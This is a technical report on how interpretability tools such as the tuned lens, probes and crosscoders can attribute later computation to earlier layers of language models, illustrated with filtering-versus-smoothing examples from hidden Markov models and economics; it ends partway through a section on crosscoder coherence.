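# How later computation leaks into interpretability explanations of earlier computation

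## What it means to explain an earlier step, and how later steps get in

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain how they produce their output. Much of it concerns large language models, which process text in many successive steps, and many of its findings take the form "at this early step, the network already represents X". To find this out, researchers pass the network's internal numbers, called activations, through a tool that turns them into words, labels or diagrams. They often build this tool using later steps, the rest of the text, or the final answer. As a result, they may attribute work to the early step that the network did later. This error is *later-computation leakage*, in which an explanation of an earlier computation contains something that the network computed or sampled, or that people learned, only afterwards.

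Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a clear case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They gave a Claude model a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose solution requires an unstated step, the planet Mars. They then applied the tuned lens, a tool that turns the activations at any layer into a guess at the next word. From 38% of the way through the network, its top guess was "red". Taken at face value, this would mean the model had its answer with most of its layers still to run. But two other tools, applied to the same run, showed Mars first and then red, both in the upper layers.

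People build the tuned lens differently from those two. For each layer, they fit a map from that layer's activations to the network's final prediction, so the map can do well by guessing that prediction. Gurnee and colleagues think it detects from early signals what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. In the first third of the network, they found that nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over an unfitted predecessor came from a constant that the fitting had added, which is the same for every input. So "red" may well be a good forecast at 38% depth, but it is poor evidence that the network had reached "red" by then.

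### The forward pass and its two axes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and then revise that vector through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers. One run of a text through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The vectors it produces are called activations, and each is identified by its layer and token position.

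The vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions that layer $\ell$ makes as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses or samples the next token from those scores.

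In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. An activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can influence a different one at layer $m$ and position $s$ only if $m > \ell$ and $s \ge t$. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that, as a result, if two texts share their first $n$ tokens, the activations at those $n$ positions are identical in every layer, whatever follows. So if rewriting the end of a text changes the explanation of an activation before the rewritten part, the change comes from the interpretability tool, because the activation itself is the same.

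Within one pass, information moves up the layers and forward through the text, but never down the layers. Layer 70 at position 19 has no effect on layer 3 at position 20. This can lead a model to answer incorrectly. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, where a model sometimes resolves the first step at such a late layer that too few layers remain for the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures.

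The one regular route from a model's later layers back to its earlier ones is through the text it writes, because each token it samples becomes the input at the next position. The lowest layer at position 20 can therefore hold something that took all 80 layers at position 19 to work out. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which proves limits on what a transformer can do without writing out intermediate steps, treats those written tokens as the links between one pass and the next. If a model has just written "the planet is Mars", then finding Mars in its second layer one token later shows only that the model has taken in its own text. This is easy to miss when a researcher replays a finished transcript in a single pass, because all the activations arrive at once and nothing marks which tokens the model sampled.

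A claim about an early step concerns a particular layer and token position, which this report calls the *cut*. Anything that could have influenced the activation there counts as earlier. This includes the layers below it at the same or earlier positions and, if the model sampled any of those tokens, all the layers that produced them. Everything computed after the cut counts as later and doesn't belong in the explanation. Neither do activations at earlier prompt positions in the same or a higher layer, because nothing carried their results to the cut.

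### The tools

Most tools translate activations into a form that is easier to interpret. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. A *lens* maps an intermediate activation to a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. A *feature dictionary*, usually a sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Each entry, called a *latent*, ideally stands for one concept. A *crosscoder* is a feature dictionary that covers several layers at once. A *transcoder* stands in for an MLP block and predicts the block's output from its input through a few active latents, which lets researchers trace what feeds into what. A *verbaliser* is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them in sentences.

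Other tools measure how an activation affects the output. *Patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in an activation, and computing it means working backwards from the output to the activation through every layer between them.

### Three claims about a cut

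Let X be some fact, such as the answer to a sum. A researcher might claim that the activation at the cut carries information about X, that the model has computed X by then, or that the model uses X from there. These claims of presence, computation and use are easy to confuse, but even in very simple cases one can be true while another is false.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =. Suppose we examine the activation at the equals sign just after attention has copied the numbers and signs there, before any arithmetic. It contains complete information about 49, because the numbers and signs determine it, and a powerful enough probe could output 49 for this sum and the right answer for others like it. But the network has not yet computed even 21, so it cannot be using 49. In the actual run, 21 reached the top of a lens's ranking at about 71% of the network's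 depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments located the computation at the same depths.

Presence is a weak claim for a general reason. Write $R$ for the activation just before the output, $S$ for the scores that the model computes from it, $\hat{Z}$ for the top-scoring answer and $Z$ for the correct one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) starts from the data-processing inequality, which for these quantities can be written

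$$I(Z;R) \ge I(Z;S) \ge I(Z;\hat{Z}),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that each quantity carries about the right answer. Each step of processing can keep information about $Z$ or lose it, but cannot add any. The same reasoning applies further down the stack: taken across all positions, an early layer carries at least as much information about the answer as any later layer does. What the later layers change is its form. The paper adds a miniature example in which a model always outputs class zero although its second score fixes the correct answer exactly. A probe is then right every time the model is wrong. The information survives to the last step, and the model never acts on it.

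A claim that a model has computed X is the hardest of the three to test. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that can be computed from an activation from one that is encoded in it, and warn that a complex probe may itself compute the property. The usual safeguard is to keep the probe simple and also train the same probe on random labels. Accuracy on the random labels shows how much the probe's own capacity can achieve, and the gap between the two accuracies is what capacity does not explain. This helps, but even a simple probe can pick up something that is only correlated with X. Perhaps the best we can say is that a model has computed X once X is in a form that later layers could use without recomputing it, which is a matter of degree.

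Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model's activations. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues, between characters whose expertise ranged from high-school student to professor and who never stated their credentials. A linear probe predicted the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for chance. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise, added the difference in activations at a chosen layer, and measured how far a readout at the last layer moved towards the other dialogue. On a scale where one means all the way, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. The late figure is high partly because a patch at the readout layer itself scores one by construction. The early figure is more informative,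 because it shows that the patch had almost no effect at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

That result comes from one model and a small corpus that the model wrote itself. Removing information may also have no effect because copies elsewhere in the network preserve the output, as Barez and colleagues note. Still, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern in much smaller, two-layer networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode nesting depth early on, but deleting the directions they used changed almost nothing, while blocking a single attention link ruined performance.

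A model may also use information that a probe fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer activations flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims on a finer scale of six levels. The lowest is presence. The fifth is use, which requires an intervention to change behaviour through the claimed pathway. The highest is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict cases it was not fitted to. They also point out that a substitute can preserve a network's behaviour without reproducing its computation. From here on, an explanation is called *faithful* when its steps are the steps the model takes.

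### Four ways in

The field has no settled names for the ways material from later steps can enter an explanation of an earlier one. This report uses its own categories, based on the point at which that material enters.

In *reading-time leakage*, the tool takes later activations as input when it explains a given run. For example, a crosscoder may read layers 10 to 30 while a researcher cites its latents as a description of layer 10. This kind of leakage is the easiest to detect, because a researcher can hold everything up to the step being explained fixed, change what comes after, and check whether the explanation changes.

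*Fitting-time leakage* passes that check. The tool reads only earlier activations, but its builders fitted its parameters to predict or affect later ones, as with the tuned lens, so the parameters contain information about later computation before the run begins. Parameters can also add information from other sources. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a verbaliser on the biographies of invented people and had it describe the activations of a model that had never seen them. The verbaliser named the right attributes 12% to 50% of the time, where a true reading of the activations should have scored zero. That information didn't come from a later layer, but the mistake is similar because a reader would have attributed to the activations information that only the verbaliser had.

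The remaining two routes depend on people's choices and can occur even when the tool works correctly. *Selection leakage* occurs when someone already knows the outcome when choosing which runs, components or examples to explain. Suppose a researcher has a hundred runs, keeps the sixty in which the model answered correctly, and finds an early latent active in all sixty. Without checking the other forty runs, the researcher can't tell whether the latent had anything to do with success.

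In *labelling leakage*, the person or model that describes a feature has seen later text or the answer. For example, suppose a latent is active at the end of a couplet's first line. An annotator who has seen the whole couplet might label it "planning the rhyme", while one who has seen only the first line would label it "end of line". The latent and its activations are the same in both cases. One explanation can have several of these kinds of leakage at once, and preventing one does not prevent the others.

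### When later activations belong in the evidence

Researchers still need later activations to test whether the model uses information from an earlier step, because any such use happens later. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information upstream, then checking whether the downstream computation changes as expected. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of a network component into the earlier causes of its activation and its later effects. Researchers go wrong when they treat evidence about effects as evidence about content, for example by reporting that layer 10 contains the answer because a patch there changes the model's answer.

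Gurnee and colleagues faced this problem with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. The middle layers may have represented the animal, with later layers looking up its number of legs. Or the "spider" direction may already have included some of the answer "8", so that the swap inserted a new answer directly. They therefore also swapped the answers themselves and compared the depths at which each kind of swap worked. Across their two-step prompts, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is hard to explain if the concept swaps worked only because they also swapped the answer. They made all these measurements on the output, which comes after any cut between earlier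 and later layers, but the results still support a conclusion about the order of the earlier computation.

Later evidence can also help reconstruct what an earlier state probably was. Statisticians call this smoothing, whereas filtering uses only the observations up to that moment. Smoothing may give the better estimate, but it would be a mistake to present that estimate as something the network had already computed at the time.

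## Filtering and smoothing, and how far the comparison holds for a network

Engineers who track an aircraft by radar get a noisy reading every few seconds. They can estimate its noon position either at noon, from the readings so far, or the next day, from the whole recording. The later estimate is usually better, because an aircraft that was over the coast at five past twelve can't have been far from it at noon.

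Let $x_t$ be the hidden state at time $t$ (here the true position) and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the observations. Filtering uses the observations up to $t$, and smoothing uses all of them:

$$\text{filtered: } p(x_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{smoothed: } p(x_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_T).$$

The two agree at the last step and can differ at every step before it.

### A two-state example

A hidden Markov model is a simple setting for both filtering and smoothing. Its hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and it emits an observation at each step. Suppose the state is A or B, with even odds at the start, and stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Each observation is a or b, and it matches the state with probability 0.8. An observer sees a, b, b.

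The forward–backward algorithm starts with a forward sweep, which gives the filtered estimates. At each step it predicts the new state from the old estimate, multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the observation in that state, and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. At step 1 the prediction is just the even prior:

$$p(A_1 \mid a) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80.$$

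For step 2 the predicted probability of A is $0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the observation b then lowers it:

$$p(A_2 \mid a,b) = \frac{0.74 \times 0.2}{0.74 \times 0.2 + 0.26 \times 0.8} = 0.416.$$

For step 3 the prediction is $0.416 \times 0.9 + 0.584 \times 0.1 = 0.433$, and so

$$p(A_3 \mid a,b,b) = \frac{0.433 \times 0.2}{0.433 \times 0.2 + 0.567 \times 0.8} = 0.16.$$

The backward sweep works from the end. Let $\beta_t(A)$ be the probability of all the observations after step $t$, given that the state at step $t$ was A. Nothing follows step 3, so $\beta_3$ is 1 for both states. Then

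$$\beta_2(A) = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26, \qquad \beta_2(B) = 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74,$$

$$\beta_1(A) = 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.26 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.106,$$

$$\beta_1(B) = 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.26 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.538.$$

Multiplying the filtered estimate by these and rescaling gives the smoothed one:

$$p(A_1 \mid a,b,b) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.106}{0.80 \times 0.106 + 0.20 \times 0.538} = 0.44.$$

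The same calculation at step 2 gives 0.20.

| Step | Observation | Filtered probability of A | Smoothed probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | b | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 3 | b | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At step 1 the two estimates favour different states. The first observation makes A four times as likely as B, but two b's in a row are about five times as likely after a start in B as after a start in A.

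Both numbers are correct. Of all the runs that begin with a, 80% started in A, but of those that continue with b, b, only 44% did. Smoothing is the better method for inferring the starting state, though the gain is small in so short a sequence, where the best guess is right 82% of the time with all three observations and 80% with the first alone. But an observer at step 1 had seen only the first a, so 0.80 is the right value for what they could have believed then, and 0.44 is wrong. A chart of the smoothed estimates would make the observer appear to lean towards B before any b had arrived.

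The filtered estimate is also the average of the smoothed estimates over all possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. If the first symbol is a, the continuations aa, ab, ba and bb give smoothed probabilities of 0.95, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.44, and their weighted average is exactly 0.80.

### Two-sided estimates in economics

Economists have long used a smoother under the name of a filter. The Hodrick–Prescott filter splits a series $y_t$, such as the logarithm of share prices, into a smooth trend $g_t$ and a cycle around it. It picks the trend that minimises

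$$\sum_t (y_t - g_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \big[(g_t - g_{t-1}) - (g_{t-1} - g_{t-2})\big]^2,$$

so that the trend stays close to the data without changing slope too abruptly. For quarterly data nearly everyone sets $\lambda$ to 1,600.

Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, points out that the filter's trend at any date depends on the whole sample, including later data. Under one set of assumptions about the data, the filter is identical to the Kalman smoother, which does for continuous quantities what the forward–backward algorithm does for A and B. Hamilton applied the filter to the S&P 500 and US consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. Past changes in the two series were of little use in predicting later ones. But after he removed the trend, what remained of each series, its cycle, was highly predictable both from its own past and from the other series.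 The cycles could "predict" the future because they were "by construction a function of future realizations".

Hamilton's chart of share prices shows how this misleads. The trend estimated from the full sample is almost flat through the 2000s, so the booms and the crash look like temporary swings around it. He also recomputed the trend at each date using only the data up to that date, and this one-sided trend rises in the expansions and falls in the recessions. Someone looking at the market in early 2009 didn't know it was about to recover and would have thought much of the fall was permanent. An economist who uses the full-sample trend to judge how people should have acted at the time is assuming they knew what happened later.

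The one-sided version removes the false foresight but not every artefact. Hamilton notes that its trend and cycle are still predictable from their own past, unlike the share prices. He prefers to define the cycle as the error of a two-year forecast made from four recent values. Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment on Hamilton's paper, objects that this method also puts patterns into the data and that its trend lags behind the series by construction. Some lag is probably unavoidable without later data, since a turning point is hard to recognise until some time after it.

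### Later tokens bring new information

Nobody seems to have used the distinction between filtering and smoothing to evaluate interpretability tools, so applying it to them is an analogy. The closest published work is *Priors in Time* (2025), which separates the part of an activation that earlier text predicts from the part that is new. It addresses how the past shapes an activation, not whether a tool uses later information.

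The analogy is close across positions in the text. The tokens are the observations, the hidden state is some fact about their source, such as the topic or the writer's mood, and the network is the observer. As the proof about shared beginnings showed, an activation at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. It can therefore carry no more information about the hidden state than the filtered estimate does, and it may carry much less.

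Smoothing helps radar engineers because they want to know about the aircraft, which is hidden. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, want to know about the observer, which here is the network, and they can already record its activations exactly. Later text can give them more evidence about the writer's mood, but not about what the network had inferred about that mood by position $t$, except as a check on how the network used that inference afterwards.

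Because of the averaging property, hindsight in a probe's training labels is less dangerous than it looks. Suppose researchers label each position with the smoothed probability of some state and fit a probe by least squares, using only the activation at that position as input. The labels contain information from the future, but the probe cannot reproduce it. With enough representative data, the fit averages over possible futures and produces the same probe as filtered labels would. Hindsight becomes a problem if later tokens enter the probe's input, or if someone presents the hindsight label itself as what the network believed.

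Whether text the model writes itself adds new information depends on how the program running the model picks each token. If it picks at random from the model's probabilities, each draw is new information, just as a user's next message is. If it always takes the top-scoring token, the prompt determines the whole continuation. An ideal reader with the model's weights could then work out the later tokens from the prompt alone, so those tokens add computation but no new information.

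### Filtered beliefs in the residual stream

A network could predict text fairly well without anything like a filter, for instance by looking only at the last few tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers do more than that. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate the right filtered estimate at every token. They call this estimate the belief state. If $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities and the token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

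$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each move between states together with the emission of $x$, and the denominator rescales the result. This is one step of the forward sweep written as a matrix product. There is no backward sweep.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the correct belief, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone does not produce the fractal.

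A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs themselves with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). They matched the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network therefore represented more than it needed to predict the next token, presumably because the extra detail helps predict later tokens.

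A realistic process would have very many joint states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the parts. A belief over all the combinations takes 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part take only 10. The trained transformer ended up using about 10 dimensions, with a nearly separate subspace for each part. *Beliefs in feedback*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, extends the belief update to several agents that act as well as observe and exchange information. There too, the belief depends only on the history so far.

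Other evidence suggests that transformers learn the procedure rather than just memorising sequences. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares the uncertainty in a small transformer's predictions with the exact value from the forward sweep. The two values matched closely over the training length of 20 tokens and stayed close at 50 tokens. The transformer's uncertainty also fell when an observation clearly identified the state and rose when the observation was ambiguous.

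Large language models seem to do something similar with processes they weren't trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed by the team. Linear probes recovered the correct belief with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the team overwrote the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied, most reliably for changes in the last third of the layers. Changes in early layers tended not to last, because later layers restored the original prediction.

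Those probes may make the models look better than they are. Balcells and colleagues also fitted tuned lenses to the true next-letter probabilities, and for most combinations of model and process, the lenses' predictions from the activations were better than the models' own outputs. So even a method that uses only past tokens, and therefore avoids hindsight, can extract a better estimate than the one the network uses. The team also can't rule out that the probes are detecting other features that happen to allow a belief to be decoded.

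Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used ordinary English documents instead of strings of three letters. He had a language model write them while he steered its activations along one of eight directions at each token. The active direction followed a hidden Markov chain around a ring, moving to a neighbour about every 20 tokens. He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone. The best probe of the transformer's beliefs had an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time. The ideal filter, which uses the chain and the writer model's exact probabilities, was correct 76.2% of the time.

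Jerpelea also trained a control on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven. The control's $R^2$ on the ring documents was 0.41, so most of the score comes from recognising the current direction and the rest from knowing how directions follow one another. The rest corresponds to the prediction step of the forward sweep. As expected, it vanished before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This test is the most realistic of these and has the weakest match, so the evidence for precise filtering in everyday text is still weak.

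### Later layers bring computation, not information

The analogy is looser along the layers. Let $H_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ across all positions. Each layer is a fixed function of the one below, $H_{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}(H_\ell)$, with no fresh observation and no chance involved. So for any fact $z$ about the input or the answer,

$$p(z \mid H_\ell, H_{\ell+1}, \dots, H_L) = p(z \mid H_\ell).$$

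Filtering and smoothing therefore give the same result on this axis for an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, in line with the data-processing inequality. If an explanation of layer $\ell$ already had access to every position at that layer, any leak from later layers consists of the computation that turned the information into a usable form.

Real readers have limits, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* supplies a measure that takes them into account. Its example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense they are full of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and defines

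$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of the family can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without it. The $R^2$ of a linear probe is one such measure. Usable information can grow with computation, as it does when someone decodes the messages. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

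Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, caught a network halfway through such a step. They trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and looked at the residual stream twice, after attention and again after the MLP block. Only after the MLP did it match the correct beliefs. After attention it held a different fractal, which over a middle range of the process's settings closely matched the formula

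$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

This takes the prior for the current state $S_d$ and adds a correction for each token $z_s$, each computed without using the other tokens. Attention can compute such a sum in parallel, whereas the forward sweep must process the tokens in order.

The two-state example shows how far that sum is from a belief. For the observations a, a, a, the corrections for A at step 3 are 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30. Adding them to the prior of 0.50 gives 1.23, which is not a valid probability, while the correct filtered value is 0.95. A tool that reads the residual stream after the MLP to describe it after attention would report a belief of 0.95 at a point where the network had only the terms needed to compute it, and would attribute the computation to attention. Its account of how the network works would be wrong, even though the tool would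 have added no information about the tokens.

The three-bit process raises a similar problem. Shai and colleagues could read the belief states linearly only from the activations of all the layers joined into one vector, not from any single layer. That is good evidence that the network represents the belief states somewhere, but it doesn't show how early they form, because the vector includes the last layer as well as the first.

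### Why one position is not enough

The argument about layers holds only if $H_\ell$ includes every position. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the lowest-layer activation at "is", before any attention, reflects only that word and its place in the sentence. If attention in layer 12 moves information about France to "is", then layer 20 at that position contains a fact that layer 5 may lack, and a tool that reads layer 20 to describe layer 5 adds information as well as computation. Most probes and dictionaries read one position at a time. Shai and colleagues' regression did too, so part of what it gained from joining the layers may have come from information that attention moved from other positions.

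The phrase is "may lack" because a trace of France could already be there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last position. The exceptions require specially arranged weights, or steps such as rounding the numbers. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activations, and in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models, different prompts' activations were clearly separated at every layer they measured. In principle, a single vector identifies the whole prompt once attention has run.

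Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that last vector alone to future work. Their algorithm needs the activations at all positions of a layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation. A difference large enough to tell two prompts apart may also be far too small for later layers to use. If so, France would be effectively absent for a linear probe on layer 5 at "is", and perhaps for the network's next layer, until attention delivered it in a stronger form.

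## Feature dictionaries that read later layers to describe earlier ones

A sparse autoencoder covers one layer, so describing a whole network takes one autoencoder per layer. Many concepts persist in the residual stream for several layers, and each autoencoder learns its own copy of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which the network combines two concepts into a third over a few layers and then keeps all three. Separate autoencoders would need 13 latents for this, mostly duplicates, while three latents would be enough if each could cover several layers.

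Their solution, the crosscoder, has latents of this kind. Write $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and $f$ for the list of latent activations, most of which are zero. The encoder adds up contributions from all the layers, and a separate decoder for each layer turns the result back into an activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = D_\ell f + c_\ell.$$

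ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $i$ of $D_\ell$, written $d_{\ell,i}$, is the vector that latent $i$ contributes at layer $\ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|d_{\ell,i}\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with the total length of each active latent's decoder vectors.

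Each latent has a single activation per token for the whole stack, and the loss doesn't require that activation to be computed from the layer it describes. If layer 30 helps reconstruct layer 10's activations, training will give layer 30 weight in the encoder, which amounts to smoothing along the layers. Because the encoder reads one token position at a time, later layers can also add information that attention has brought in from other positions, as well as further computation.

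Lindsey and colleagues call this basic version acausal, and they also describe two restricted ones.

| Variant | Layers a latent reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers covered | All the layers covered |
| Weakly causal | One | That layer and every later one |
| Strictly causal | One | Only what the network computes afterwards, such as the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and every later one |

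A strictly causal crosscoder with MLP outputs is called a cross-layer transcoder. Barez and colleagues use "causal" slightly more loosely, for any crosscoder that reads only layers up to the current one, so a latent can read several layers.

### Anthropic's experiments

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, since it didn't have to learn the same concept again at each layer. But each of its latents has weights at all 18 layers, so it takes about 18 times as much computation to train as an autoencoder latent. At large training budgets, the crosscoder needed roughly twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

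Weakly causal crosscoders fell between the two in the compute they required. They needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal crosscoder to perform as well. Losing access to later layers can explain only part of that gap, because a weakly causal latent also loses access to the layers below the one it reads and can't help reconstruct any earlier layer.

Lindsey and colleagues found both causal variants useful for simplifying diagrams of how latents affect one another. Suppose one latent reads layer 1 and writes to every later layer, and a second reads layer 10 and responds to what the first writes there. The diagram can then connect the two directly and leave out the eight layers in between. They warn that "the causal description it provides likely differs from that of the underlying model". They also present the study as preliminary and leave open how to check such diagrams.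 If the warning applies to crosscoders that never read a later layer, it applies more strongly to those that do.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a narrower crosscoder that bears more directly on when something is computed. Its latents read only the residual stream just before an MLP block, but reconstruct both that stream and the block's output. The latents split into three clear groups, which write mainly to the stream before the block, mainly to the block's output, or to both. One latent in the output group was active on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the individual words. This suggests that the block itself forms the general concept, although the crosscoder's encoder has to approximate the block's computation to predict its output.

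### A latent that appears one layer too early

A small example shows how an acausal crosscoder can misplace a computation. Layer 1 of a network holds two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each of which is 1 with probability 1/4. Layer 2 holds $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. A crosscoder covers both layers, and one of its latents reads only layer 2, so its activation equals $a$ XOR $b$.

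What will this latent write to layer 1? Ignoring the sparsity term, the least-squares decoder reproduces the average of each bit given the latent's activation. When the latent is on, exactly one bit is 1, and by symmetry each bit has a 1/2 chance of being that one. When the latent is off, both bits are 0 in nine cases out of ten and both are 1 in the tenth, so each bit averages 1/10. The decoder at layer 1 is the difference between these averages:

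$$d_1 = (0.5 - 0.1,\; 0.5 - 0.1) = (0.4,\, 0.4).$$

Writing this vector reduces the squared error at layer 1 by a fifth compared with a constant guess, so the training objective favors it. The XOR latent then seems to be present at layer 1 on a chart of decoder weights, although layer 1 never computed XOR.

A researcher might train a probe on layer 1 to check whether it represents XOR. The rule "$a + b$ is greater than 1/2" predicts XOR correctly unless both bits are 1, which happens on 1/16 of inputs. The probe is therefore right on 15/16 of inputs, whereas always guessing 0 is right on only 10/16. Because the probe and the dictionary have picked up the same correlation, both make it look as if layer 1 represents XOR. On data in which each bit is 1 half the time, the decoder at layer 1 would be (0, 0), and no threshold on a weighted sum of the bits could be right on more than 3/4 of inputs.

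The example depends on the dictionary being incomplete. If the crosscoder also had one latent for $a$ and one for $b$, these would reconstruct layer 1 perfectly and the XOR latent would have nothing to add there. But dictionaries for real networks always leave some reconstruction error, which a latent for a feature computed later can usually reduce.

A weakly causal crosscoder can't make this particular mistake, because a latent that reads layer 2 has no decoder at layer 1. This restriction removes reading-time leakage but not fitting-time leakage. For example, suppose two latents read layer 1 and compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. The first is active when only $a$ is 1, the second is active when only $b$ is 1, and their sum is exactly $a$ XOR $b$. If both write to layer 2, the crosscoder's encoder computes from first-layer inputs what the network computes in its second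 layer.

### Where a latent's activation comes from

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured how far the decoder weights of real crosscoders misrepresent what their latents depend on. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of each of four language models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B. For each latent $i$ they computed a ratio they call coherence:

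$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

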